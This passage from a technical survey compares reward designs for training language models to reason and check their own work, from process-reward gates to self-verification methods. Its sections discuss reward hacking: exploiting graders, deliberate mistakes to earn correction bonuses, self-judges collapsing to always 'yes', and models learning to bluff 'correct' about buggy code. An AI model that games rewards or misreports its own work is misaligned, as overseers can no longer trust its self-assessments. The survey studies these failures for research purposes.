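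Fading the weight fixed most of this, but the resulting 6.2% rate is still about twenty times the rate with the outcome reward alone. Nearly all of the benefit came on Fine Cut, which needs the most turns. On the other three tasks, the average score was 0.568 with fading and 0.559 with the outcome reward alone. The researchers chose when to fade the weight after watching the fixed-weight model deteriorate, so a new task might need a trial run first.

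The model with the fading weight used self-correction wording in almost twice as many turns as the outcome-only model. Zhao and colleagues counted this wording but did not assess whether the corrections were valid, so the increase could reflect better checking or just phrasing that persisted from the first 20 updates.

### Gates

A gate uses one reward to decide whether the other counts. The four responses get very different advantages under different gates:

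| Rule | Sound | Lucky | Fluent | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the step score to right answers only | +1.33 | +0.60 | −0.97 | −0.97 |
| Multiply the outcome reward by the step score | +1.63 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Compare step scores among right answers, then add that advantage to the outcome advantage | +2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Use step scores only if every answer is wrong | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
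| Reward the answer only if every step passes | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

(The last row treats a step score of 0.9 as a pass.)

In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply the first rule to programming, with a method they originally called Posterior-GRPO. A response earns its step score only if its program passes every test. They trained the grader on pairs of reasoning texts, using a language model to improve or damage the originals. The grader was weak, preferring the better reasoning in 62.6% of 219 hand-checked pairs, when guessing would get 50%. Even so, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 58.5% on coding benchmarks with the step score, compared with 54.9% without it. A weak grader is less dangerous under this rule because the policy gets no step score for a program that fails any test.

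*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the third rule. It computes an outcome advantage across the whole group and a separate step advantage among only the responses with right answers, then adds the two. The lucky response gets 1 − 1 = 0, so training no longer reinforces it. When every answer is right, the outcome advantages are all zero, but the step advantages still separate good reasoning from bad. A lucky response can then get a negative advantage, which never happens with an outcome reward alone.

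During training of Qwen2.5-7B, the share of responses with zero outcome advantage rose from about 40% to 69%. Accuracy on OlympiadBench peaked at 46.3% with the outcome reward, then fell to 43.0%, while PAPO reached 51.3%. Across five models and six benchmarks, PAPO scored higher in 28 of 30 comparisons. PAPO gives its LLM judge a reference solution and limits its scores to 0, 0.5 or 1. This coarse scale is useful because PAPO magnifies small differences. If the only two correct responses had step scores of 0.90 and 0.89, their step advantages would still be +1 and −1.

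Multiplying the two rewards, the second rule in the table, reached only 46.7%. Tan and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that the product provides almost no signal when all the answers are right and have similar step scores. This can't explain why PAPO did better, because in an all-right group the product equals the step score, and GRPO standardises it into exactly the advantages that PAPO would give. The second is that the product weakens the step signal in groups with both right and wrong answers, the only groups where the two rules differ. In the four-response example, the gap between the sound and lucky responses is 1.63 with the product and 2 with PAPO, which seems a small difference to account for more than four points of accuracy. PAPO's advantages are also larger overall, so bigger updates may have contributed.

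The first three rules all leave the fluent and poor responses tied. They give no credit for the good steps in a response like D, and the model learns nothing from a group with no right answers. Such groups are common. In *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave eight responses per problem and got none right on 45.6% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition-style questions, and 82.9% of those in a harder set. VeriGate therefore uses the step scores only when every answer in the group is wrong. In all other groups it is ordinary GRPO, so it rewards the lucky response as much as the sound one.

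When the step scores do apply, VeriGate adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps in the response, then standardises these totals across the group. A good early step that leads to more good steps gets the most credit, but the totals also depend on a step's position. If every response has three steps that each score 0.9, the totals are 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9, and the advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Training then discourages the last step even though it scored as high as the first.

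Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every total leaves the advantages unchanged, and they argue that this blocks a common form of reward hacking. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover a writing style that raises every *step score* by 0.1, because that raises earlier totals more than later ones. In a ten-step response, it adds 1.0 to the first total and 0.1 to the last.

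The paper reports relative gains averaging about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy rose by about 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively. On the AIME, the larger model improved from 6.67% to 10.00%, which is one more problem out of 30.

The gate seems to matter more than the way VeriGate distributes credit. Without the gate, the smaller model scored 34.0% on 500 problems from MATH, down from 41.6%. A cruder method that multiplied all the step scores scored 14.2% without the gate and 39.6% with it. The design's weakness is that it relies on the PRM for the hardest problems, where Agrawal and colleagues found that PRM scores were least consistent with whether the answer was right.

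The last and strictest rule in the table rewards an answer only if the program verifies every step, so lucky correct answers and fluent wrong ones get no reward. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on their synthetic problems, it worked better than their weighted sums. Process checking as a whole raised first-attempt accuracy by 4–5% on problems longer than those in training.

A strict gate, which gives no reward if any step fails, would be much harder to use with a fallible grader. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps and its errors are independent, a perfect 20-step solution will pass only 36% of the time. The gate could also penalise useful reflection, because a response that makes a mistake and then fixes it would still get no reward if the grader counts the mistake as a failed step.

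*BoT-GRPO* (2026) has a milder version of the same problem. It adds step scores to an outcome reward, but by default every step after the first error scores zero. In the earlier equation example, a reflection that finds and repairs the faulty expansion would earn no step credit because it comes after the first error. The response could still earn the outcome reward for reaching x = 11.

### Centring the scores of wrong answers

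Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, keep the step scores of wrong answers but remove their average. Their method, PROGRS, uses these advantages:

right answer: outcome advantage + λ × step score

wrong answer: outcome advantage + λ × (step score − average step score of the group's wrong answers)

In the four-response example, the wrong answers have an average step score of 0.55. With λ = 1, the advantages are +1.90 for sound, +1.30 for lucky, −0.65 for fluent and −1.35 for poor. Training still discourages the fluent response, but less than the poor one. The lucky response gets a bonus of 0.3 on top of its outcome advantage, because PROGRS gives every right answer a bonus. PROGRS therefore never penalises poor reasoning behind a right answer, whereas PAPO can.

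One example asks for the largest value of (wx + xy + yz) / (w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. The model assumed all four numbers were equal and answered 3/4, but the correct maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The solution was well organised and received a step score of 0.736. The average step score for wrong answers in the group was 0.643, so centring reduced the bonus to 0.736 − 0.643 = 0.093.

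Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 74.9% on MATH-500 with PROGRS, compared with 69.7% for outcome-only training that used twice as many responses per problem. On AMC problems, the scores were 59.0% and 52.0%. Without centring, PROGRS scored 67.8% on MATH-500, slightly below the 68.4% of outcome-only training with the same number of responses. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PROGRS was ahead on three benchmarks but scored 57.0% on AMC, compared with 66.0% for one outcome-only model.

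Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that centring makes training less noisy without changing the expected gradient, which is the average direction of the update. They use a standard identity about the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make a given response more likely. Averaged over everything the policy might write, this direction is zero, because the probabilities always sum to 1. Subtracting a constant from every reward therefore doesn't change the average update.

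But PROGRS subtracts the constant only from wrong answers, and the identity doesn't hold for them alone. Take a model with a single parameter that controls its chance of being right, currently 60%. In the usual parametrisation, *z* is +0.4 for a right answer and −0.6 for a wrong one:

all responses: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × (−0.6) = 0

wrong responses only: −0.6

The average over wrong responses points in the direction that makes the model wrong more often. Subtracting a positive multiple of it pushes the model towards right answers, so centring does change the expected gradient, in effect by making the outcome reward larger. The claim that it doesn't would be true only for a problem the model never solves, because then every response is wrong.

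This is a mistake in the explanation, and the method may work *because* of the change. A comparison in the paper supports this reading. When the researchers subtracted one average from all responses, right and wrong, the identity did apply, but that version scored 63.8% on MATH-500 with four responses per problem, compared with 74.1% for PROGRS.

### Filtering responses

Ye and colleagues found a way to use step scores without adding them to the reward. Their method, PROF, samples more responses than it needs, discards some, and trains on the rest with an ordinary outcome reward:

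1. Average the step scores of each response, with a penalty if the response has only one step or too many.
2. Multiply the result by +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. This is the response's consistency score.
3. Sort the right and wrong answers separately.
4. Keep as equal a number of each as possible, taking the right answers with the highest consistency scores.

The paper is inconsistent about which *wrong* answers to keep. According to the abstract and introduction, PROF keeps those with weak step scores, which would be the poor response in the four-response example. But the algorithm keeps those with the lowest consistency scores, so it would keep the fluent response (−0.9) over the poor one (−0.2). The main text and a figure caption agree with the algorithm.

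The choice matters because GRPO discourages whichever wrong answers remain. If PROF keeps the sound and poor responses, training does not discourage the good steps in the fluent response. If it keeps the sound and fluent ones, training discourages wrong answers that the grader scores highly. Either could be sensible. One variant, PROF-POS, avoids the issue by choosing at random which wrong answers to keep.

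Average accuracy across five benchmarks was:

| Model | Outcome only | Weighted sum | PROF-POS | PROF with both groups sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

PROF-POS beat outcome-only training on all three models. Sorting the wrong answers as well helped one model and hurt another. Random filtering did only slightly better than ordinary GRPO, so the step scores contributed to the improvement. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter PRM with a much weaker one barely changed the results.

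The filter is not very precise, though. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the right answers removed 65.88% of those with flawed reasoning, while discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. Filtering would therefore reduce the share of right answers with flawed reasoning from 26.28% to about 18%. After training, Claude found flawed reasoning in 6% of the right answers from PROF and 8% of those from ordinary GRPO.

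Filtering limits what the policy can gain by exploiting the grader, because a high step score can't increase the reward for a right answer. A high score can still make a response more likely to be kept, so some incentive to exploit the grader remains. Generating responses also takes a lot of compute, and PROF discards some of them. It adds no signal when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong.

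### When an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, when it is safe to add a second reward. Their result is about reinforcement learning in general. To apply it to a language model, let Φ be any function that assigns a number, called a *potential*, to the text written so far. Each step then earns the change in potential:

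added reward = Φ(text after the step) − Φ(text before the step)

(If training discounts later rewards, the first term is multiplied by the discount factor.) The potential must be zero once the response is finished. Suppose the potential is 0.6 before the model starts writing. One response makes no mistakes, and another makes a mistake and fixes it:

| Response | Potential over time | Added rewards | Total |
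|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 0.6 → 0.8 → 0.9 → 0 | +0.2, +0.1, −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Mistake, then correction | 0.6 → 0.2 → 0.8 → 0 | −0.4, +0.6, −0.8 | −0.6 |

The intermediate potentials cancel, so every response to the same problem gets the same total added reward. The added reward therefore can't change which policy is best, even if Φ comes from an unreliable grader. It also removes the incentive to make a mistake to earn credit for fixing it, because the mistake loses as much reward as the correction regains. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any added reward without this form will make the wrong policy optimal in some task.

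A quality score generally doesn't qualify as a potential-based reward, because its total differs from one response to another. In the four-response example, it adds 0.9 to the sound response and 0.3 to the lucky one. The score is meant to create this difference. If two policies always get the right answer, one by sound reasoning and the other by luck, an outcome reward gives them the same score, and so would a potential-based reward. The theorem guarantees safety only for rewards that don't rank one of these policies above the other.

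Gates don't satisfy the condition either, even though they never rank a wrong answer above a right one. Suppose a model can solve a problem in two ways. The first is right 90% of the time and has a step score of 0.3, and the second is right 70% of the time and has a step score of 0.9. If right answers earn 1 plus their step score, the expected rewards are:

first method: 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17

second method: 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.33

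The gate gives the less accurate method a higher reward. Multiplying the step score by a weight below about 0.56 would reverse this, but how low the weight must be depends on the problem. Gradually reducing the weight to zero avoids the conflict at the end of training, when only the outcome reward remains, but the model may keep habits it learned earlier.

A potential-based reward could still help a model learn faster, but only if each step has its own advantage. Ordinary GRPO gives each response a single advantage, which doesn't change when −0.6 is added to every total. A natural choice for Φ is the model's chance of eventually reaching the right answer, which continuation sampling estimates. A step that raises this chance then gets a positive reward, and a mistake gets a negative one. But a careful check that confirms a correct result gets almost no reward, as with Lee and colleagues' labels.

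## Can a model's check of its own work be scored against a known result?

RLVR already uses a program to check whether the model's final answer is right. If the model must also label its answer right or wrong, the program can compare that label with its own result and reward the model when the two match. Unlike RLERR, this doesn't need an LLM judge to decide whether a check was specific or substantive, and the reward can be the same for confirming a right answer as for catching a wrong one.

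### RISE: one checker for answers and verdicts

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, developed a method of this kind called RISE (Reinforcing Reasoning with Self-Verification). Each round of training has five steps:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each problem in a batch.
2. A program gives each solution a score: 1 for a right answer in a box, −0.5 for a wrong answer in a box, and −1 for no box.
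3. The model receives some of these solutions back, along with the three scoring rules, and has to analyse each solution and predict its score.
4. The program rewards each prediction that matches the actual score.
5. A single update trains the model on both the solutions and the predictions.

In the problem about the divisors of 36, response B answered 8 instead of 9, so its score is −0.5, and the model earns the reward for predicting −0.5 when it reviews B. Response C got 9 by luck, so its score is 1, and the model earns the reward for predicting 1. RISE therefore trains a model to judge whether an answer is right, even if the response reached it by luck.

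Liu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 8,523 maths problems using PPO, an older algorithm that estimates advantages with a second network instead of comparing the responses in a group. The table compares RISE with the same training on answers alone, averaged over five benchmarks. The last column is 100 minus RISE's solving accuracy, the most a model could score by calling every solution incorrect.

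| Model size | Solving: outcome only | Solving: RISE | Judging: outcome only | Judging: RISE | Judging: always "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 74.5% | 75.6% |
| 3B | 32.5% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 74.3% | 66.5% |
| 7B | 41.7% | 42.9% | 46.6% | 69.2% | 57.1% |

Much of the rise from 26.8% to 74.5% could reflect a switch from approving answers by default to rejecting them. The outcome-only model's 26.8% is close to the 24.0% it would have scored by approving every answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved so few problems that it would have scored slightly above 74.5% by rejecting every answer. The two larger models did score higher than they would have by giving the same verdict every time, by 7.8 and 12.1 points.

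The separate benchmarks show that even the smallest model learned to tell right answers from wrong ones on problems of moderate difficulty, but it still approved too many wrong answers on the hardest problems. On MATH, it solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 75.9% of its solutions correctly, whereas giving every solution the same verdict would have scored at most 54.6%. On the 2024 AIME, it solved 2.9% of the problems and judged 85.0% of its solutions correctly, whereas rejecting every solution would have scored about 97%.

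The 7-billion-parameter model's verdicts also helped it choose among its own answers. Liu and colleagues had it solve each problem four times, then used its verdicts to weight a vote among the answers. This raised accuracy by 1.9 points over an ordinary majority vote. Giving every answer the same verdict would have produced no gain. The 3-billion-parameter model gained only 0.2 points.

Practice at judging finished solutions had a small effect on how often the models checked their work while solving. The share of the largest model's responses containing words such as "verify" or "recheck" rose from 5.45% to 6.50%. The average accuracy of those responses rose from 26.7% to 33.2%, but nearly all of the gain came from AMC, where accuracy rose from 8.7% to 38.5%, while accuracy on Minerva fell. With 40 AMC problems and eight responses to each, the AMC percentages amount to 2 right answers out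 of 23 and 10 out of 26.

One pair of responses illustrates a better check. The problem asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The outcome-only model answered 222 and checked that it is divisible by 2 and 3, but overlooked the factor of 5. The RISE model answered 2,220 and confirmed that it ends in 0 and that its digits add up to a multiple of 3. 222 would have failed the first of those tests, although they don't show that 2,220 is the smallest such number.

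The source of the solutions the model judged also mattered. When Liu and colleagues had the model judge solutions from a finished outcome-only model instead of its own current ones, it solved problems about as well but became much worse at judging its own work. Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, saw a related problem when they trained models in rounds on prepared critiques. Each new model was better at criticising the previous model's solutions than its own.

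### Verdicts that follow feedback

Zhu (2026), in *Closing the Reflection Gap*, applied the same idea to models that write database queries. The model writes a query, sees what the database returns, and then states whether the query answered the question. This should be easier than judging a maths solution unaided, because an error message or an empty table is direct evidence. The method, RefGRPO, adds a small bonus α when the verdict matches the outcome:

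reward = outcome reward + α × (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0)

Zhu sets α to 0.1 for the first two-thirds of training and then to zero, so that the model can concentrate on the queries. Suppose a group contains every combination of answer and verdict:

| Answer | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | "Right" | 1.1 | +1.09 |
| Right | "Wrong" | 1.0 | +0.90 |
| Wrong | "Wrong" | 0.1 | −0.90 |
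| Wrong | "Right" | 0 | −1.09 |

An honest admission of a wrong answer still gets a negative advantage, but a smaller one than a false claim of success. This difference is what teaches honesty. Zhu argues that an outcome reward alone trains models to stop admitting errors, because every response with a wrong answer gets a negative advantage. However, a false claim about the same wrong answer gets the same negative advantage, so on average the outcome reward shouldn't push the verdict either way. (A verdict partway through a task could still matter if it affects whether the model tries again.)

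The main results concern underconfidence, the share of answers the model flagged as wrong that were actually right. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with up to six turns per question, this was 54.3% before training, 44.4% after outcome-only training and 7.7% with RefGRPO. But a model can lower this figure by flagging fewer answers. Zhu also reports a combined score that gives 1 for each right answer the model stands by and 0.1 for each answer it flags. Together with the two accuracies, this is enough to work out how many errors each model caught:

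| | Before training | Outcome only | RefGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 68.7% | 75.1% | 76.5% |
| Right verdicts | 73.1% | 76.2% | 77.8% |
| Right answers flagged as wrong, as a share of all answers | 3.9% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Share of wrong answers flagged | 27% | 16% | 6% |

RefGRPO nearly eliminated false alarms, but the model also stopped flagging most of its mistakes. Its verdicts were only 1.3 points more accurate than if it had called every answer right. A smaller model with a single turn per question did better. With a constant bonus of 0.1, it caught 30.2% of its errors, compared with 26.3% after outcome-only training, and at least 98.7% of the answers it flagged were wrong, compared with 76.3%.

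RISE and RefGRPO have the same limitation. Both give a model the same reward for correctly judging its answer right as for correctly judging it wrong, so when the evidence is weak, the best strategy is to give whichever verdict is true more often. That verdict is "correct" for a model that gets three answers in four right, and it was "incorrect" for the smallest RISE model. Admitting an error increases the expected reward only when the answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

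Changing the payoffs moves this threshold. *Q-Reflector* (2026) trains a model to judge whether an action on a computer screen, such as a click, had the intended effect. A correct "yes" earns 2.5 and a correct "no" earns 2, while a wrong "yes" costs 2 and a wrong "no" costs 2.5. If the chance of success is *q*, the expected rewards are:

"yes": 2.5q − 2(1 − q) = 4.5q − 2

"no": 2(1 − q) − 2.5q = 2 − 4.5q

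"Yes" is therefore the better verdict when *q* is above 4/9, or about 44%. The designers chose this threshold because a needless "no" makes the system stop or try to repair something that worked.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: checking the reasons as well

None of these rewards depends on the reasons the model gives for its verdict. In *Q-Reflector*, the model writes out what should be true before and after the action, but the reward doesn't depend on whether those conditions make sense. In a sample critique, the largest RISE model correctly rejects a geometry solution and lists four errors, without giving a correct value for any of them. The critique would have earned the same reward if the model had invented all four.

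Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into this problem when training a model to write mathematical proofs. A proof often has no final answer for a program to check, so they first needed a grader. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound logic but minor errors or missing details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap

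They then trained a model, the *verifier*, to analyse a proof and predict its score. The reward was 1 − |predicted score − expert score|, so for a proof with an expert score of 0, the verifier could get the full reward by predicting 0, even if it invented the reason.

Shao and colleagues' solution is *meta-verification*, which means checking the critique itself. Experts rated each of the verifier's analyses on whether the faults it named existed and justified its score. The researchers trained a meta-verifier on these ratings, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. An analysis that names only invented faults now earns nothing, even if its predicted score is correct.

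The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no change in how accurately it predicted scores. The meta-verifier rated this quality, and its ratings were also part of the training reward, so the verifier may partly have learned to produce analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly. But we would expect this result if the original reward had let the verifier give the right score for bad reasons.

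The proof-writing model has to write a proof followed by an evaluation of it. Provided that both follow the required format, the reward is:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is the accuracy of the model's predicted score, calculated as before, multiplied by the meta-verification rating. The main cases are:

| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
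| Correct | Recognises that it is correct | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1 |
| Correct | Invents a fatal error | 0.76 |
| Minor errors | Names them and predicts 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| Minor errors | Claims it is correct | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| Fatally flawed | Names the flaw and predicts 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Invents a different flaw and predicts 0 | 0 |
| Fatally flawed | Claims it is correct | 0 |

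A model that can't prove a theorem earns the most reward by reporting where its proof fails. If it can repair the flaw before finishing, its reward rises from 0.24 to 1, so leaving a mistake in just to report it would lower the reward. When every proof in a group is fatally flawed, the rewards differ only because of the self-assessments, and GRPO reinforces the responses that report their flaws accurately.

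The reward is easier to earn when the proof is correct. Under its instructions, the meta-verifier must check only the faults listed in an evaluation and ignore any praise. If no faults are listed, it must treat the analysis as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. A bare "I found no issues" with a predicted score of 1 should therefore get the top meta-verification rating, and if the proof is correct, the total reward would be 1.

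The proof-writing prompt requires the model to go through the key steps, say why it doubted them and explain why they are right. But only the format requirement could enforce this, and the verifier's version covers only two set phrases and a score. Unless the proof writer's format check is stricter, an empty confirmation earns the same reward as a careful one.

However, the same sentence after a fatally flawed proof earns no reward, so the model has to find out whether its proof has such a flaw. It can do this while thinking, before it writes the final response. The reward therefore gives the model a reason to check its work, but the written evaluation need not be a record of that checking.

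The one-sided rule is practical because it is easier to decide whether a named fault is real than to search a whole proof for faults. Missed faults instead lower the reward through the predicted score. Shao and colleagues later replaced the human experts by dividing the work in the same way. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked whether the faults it found were real. If the meta-verifier upheld enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the proof received 1.

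The trained model's self-assessments were informative. On problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the model refined 32 proofs of each problem separately, and the verifier scored the proofs the model rated highest above the average. With a much larger search, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, as judged by human experts. But the experiments include no model trained without the self-assessment part of the reward, so we can't tell how much that part contributed.

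### Rewarding what a check changes

A trainer can also reward a check for its effect by comparing the answers before and after it. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, an early method of this kind. The model solves a problem, then is asked to correct any errors and solve it again, without being told whether its first answer was right. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on MATH fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. The second attempt changed 4.6% of the answers from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong.

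Ordinary reinforcement learning improved both attempts but not the difference between them, because the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it alone. SCoRe tries to prevent this in two stages. In the first, the model learns to improve its second attempts while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. In the second, both attempts earn a reward for being right, and the second attempt also earns a bonus for progress. With *r*₁ and *r*₂ for the two outcome rewards, the total is:

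r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂

The researchers recommend setting α above 1. As the right-hand side shows, the total for a given second answer is then lower if the first answer was right. With α = 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3, while two right answers earn 2.

A deliberately wrong first answer raises the model's average reward only if the model corrects its wrong answers often enough. The table shows how often that is, assuming the model never changes a right answer to a wrong one and training credits the first attempt with the total reward. TIRESRAG-R1 is the document-searching model described earlier, and *SRPO* here means the method for problems with images.

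| Method | Right → right | Wrong → right | Repair rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe, α = 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | Never pays |
| SCoRe, α = 2 | 2 | 3 | Above 67% |
| TIRESRAG-R1 | 1 | 1.3 | Above 77% |
| *SRPO* | 0.75 | 0.5 | Never pays |

If each attempt is credited only with its own reward, a correct first attempt always earns more than a wrong one, whatever the size of the bonus. This may be one reason SCoRe didn't make first attempts worse. It had the highest accuracy on both attempts among the methods compared.

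The method of Bao and colleagues, called SCOP, avoids the problem by never paying for the *change*. The first solution earns 1 if it is right, and the final solution earns 1 plus a bonus if it is right, regardless of the first. Between the two, the model writes a critique. Bao and colleagues have the model write several corrections based on each critique, and reward the critique with the share that are right:

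critique reward = right corrections / all corrections − 1 if the critique contains invented claims

Hand-written rules detect the invented claims. Starting from a right answer always earns an extra 1, so a deliberate mistake doesn't pay.

With Qwen2.5-7B, SCOP raised accuracy from 71.3% on the first answer to 76.6% on the last, while the SCOP paper's version of SCoRe raised it from 72.1% to 74.8%. SCOP corrected about 41% of wrong first answers and SCoRe about 28%, although SCOP changed slightly more right answers to wrong ones. But after a right answer, the model gets about as much reward for writing "this looks fine" as for a real check. The same problem occurs with labels from sampled continuations.

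*Reflect, Retry, Reward* reinforces only the reflection between a failed attempt and a successful retry, so the first attempt is neither rewarded nor penalized. The researchers tested this on calling software functions and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. On Countdown, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 31.7% to 41.6% on the first try, and from 38.0% to 50.3% with reflection and a retry. The model corrected about 9% of its failed first attempts before training and 15% afterwards.

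Averaged over the six models trained on Countdown, first-try accuracy rose by 12.3 points, while the gain from reflecting and retrying rose from 4.8 to 8.6 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from better first answers, as in the study by Kang and colleagues, even though training rewarded only reflections. The researchers suggest that practice at reflecting improves reasoning in general.

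It is unclear what the reflections contributed, because some retries would succeed by luck without any reflection, and the experiment has no condition that measures this. A reflection could also earn the reward by working out the solution instead of diagnosing the mistake. In one example from the paper, however, training made a long, confused reflection shorter and clearer.

How often reflection helps also varies widely between tasks. *R³L* (2026) is a later method that also has models reflect and retry. During training, a 7-billion-parameter model's retry scored higher than its original attempt 73.9% of the time on simulated household tasks and 36.5% of the time in a simulated online shop. The method also trains the model to imitate corrections that worked, because the researchers found that its ability to reflect otherwise deteriorated.

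### What happens when the model supplies the result

Zhu also tested whether a model could continue training without an outside result, using its own verdict as the only reward. A partly trained RefGRPO model's accuracy rose from 67.1% to 69.9%. An outcome-only model's accuracy rose only from 68.3% to 68.8%, because it soon approved almost every answer and the rewards stopped varying. In both cases, Zhu excluded the verdict's tokens from the update, so training didn't directly reward the model for becoming more lenient.

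In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, without such a safeguard. The task was to follow instructions with several requirements, such as a length limit and a forbidden word. The model wrote each response and then judged whether it met each item on a checklist. After 400 training steps, accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark whose requirements a program can check, had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%, a failure they call *always-yes collapse*.

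They give two reasons for it. A model is often overconfident about the kinds of response it tends to write. Also, because the writer and the judge share parameters, an update can raise the reward either by improving the responses or by making the judge more permissive. Training rewards both equally, and permissiveness may be easier to learn.

A related experiment supports the second reason. Dash and colleagues used the *original* model as a separate judge that couldn't change, and accuracy after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost the same as at the start. This weak judge neither improved accuracy nor caused it to collapse.

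To stabilise self-judging, they had the model judge each item several times, trained it on examples with known labels, and penalised "yes" verdicts on responses that had failed the checklist. They also used examples from the current model that it had labelled itself with high confidence. With all of these measures, accuracy reached 77.0% after 100 steps, a modest gain over 73.9%. Training with a stronger external judge reached 85.0% after 500 steps, and training with the rule-based program reached 88.9%.

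### When bluffing pays more than checking

Even an external checker may be able to confirm only one of the two verdicts. A test can prove that a program has a bug, but passing a test doesn't prove that it has none. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when this imbalance teaches a model to bluff. They asked models to judge short Python functions and used the following rewards:

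- "Correct" always earns *b*, because the reward doesn't test this claim.
- "Buggy" earns *r* if the model gives an input on which the function fails, and nothing otherwise.

On a buggy program, the model can bluff and earn *b* for certain, or look for a failing input and earn *r* with probability *p*. Looking pays more when:

pr / b > 1

If the model finds a failing input 60% of the time and earns 1 for it, honesty pays when "correct" earns 0.5, but not when it earns 0.7. GRPO compares the two kinds of response directly. In a group of *n* responses to a buggy program, *k* of which bluff, the expected advantages are:

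bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

honest attempt: k/n × (pr − b)

(Bottman and Oblomkov don't divide by the standard deviation. Ordinary GRPO does, which moves the threshold.)

They tested the prediction on two code models, on logic puzzles and on school arithmetic. For the arithmetic, the verdict that always earned a reward was "I don't know". No run above the threshold in any of these settings ended with the model bluffing on nearly everything. Some runs slightly below it also stayed honest, because the checker rewards only successful attempts, so *p* rises during training. The model stays honest if *p* rises far enough before the model stops trying, which is the race in the paper's title.

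One experiment tested this explanation by replacing the checker with a system that rewarded honest attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's original success rate. The average reward was the same at first, but getting better at finding proofs or bugs no longer increased it. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, honesty collapsed in all nine runs with random rewards. With the real checker, five runs stayed honest and two ended in between.

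Correct programs complicate this. "Correct" is the right verdict for them, and learning to say it more often there also makes the model say it more often about buggy programs. Honesty therefore increases from the start only if:

p̃r / b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is a version of *p* that gives more weight to programs on which the model's verdict still varies, and κ is the strength of the pull from the correct programs. This pull weakens once the model's verdicts on those programs become consistent. In the code experiments, honesty in runs at pr/b = 1.25 first fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended. Training one model only on buggy programs removed the early fall, but within 30 steps that model was labeling every correct program buggy.

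Too large a reward for finding bugs has a similar drawback, because it can lead a model to report bugs in correct programs. At pr/b = 2, the two code models recognised 79% and 78% of the correct programs, about as many as before training. At pr/b = 3, they recognised only 45% and 52%.

Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a generous reward for verified attempts and reducing it once the model is good at them. On the harder logic puzzles, models trained this way were 78–82% honest at the end of training. Models trained with the lower reward from the start fell to 4–15% and recovered only to 20–47%.

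The same comparison applies to DeepSeekMath-V2 when its proof is fatally flawed. Let *u* be the chance that the verifier misses the flaw and gives the proof a 1, and let *m* be the average meta-verification rating when the model reports the flaw. Claiming that the proof is correct earns 0.24*u* from the self-assessment, and reporting the flaw earns 0.24(1 − *u*)*m*. If *m* is 0.8, reporting the flaw earns more as long as the verifier misses fewer than about 44% of such flaws. The verifier may need to miss even fewer, because this calculation leaves out the incentive that correct proofs create to claim correctness.

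A model that has learned to bluff may still be able to tell whether the goal of a logic puzzle can be derived. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe to read this from the model's internal activity. They then applied the probe unchanged to ten models whose honesty had collapsed, and which now called almost every goal derivable. Given one puzzle with a derivable goal and one without, the probe still scored the derivable one higher 92–99% of the time.

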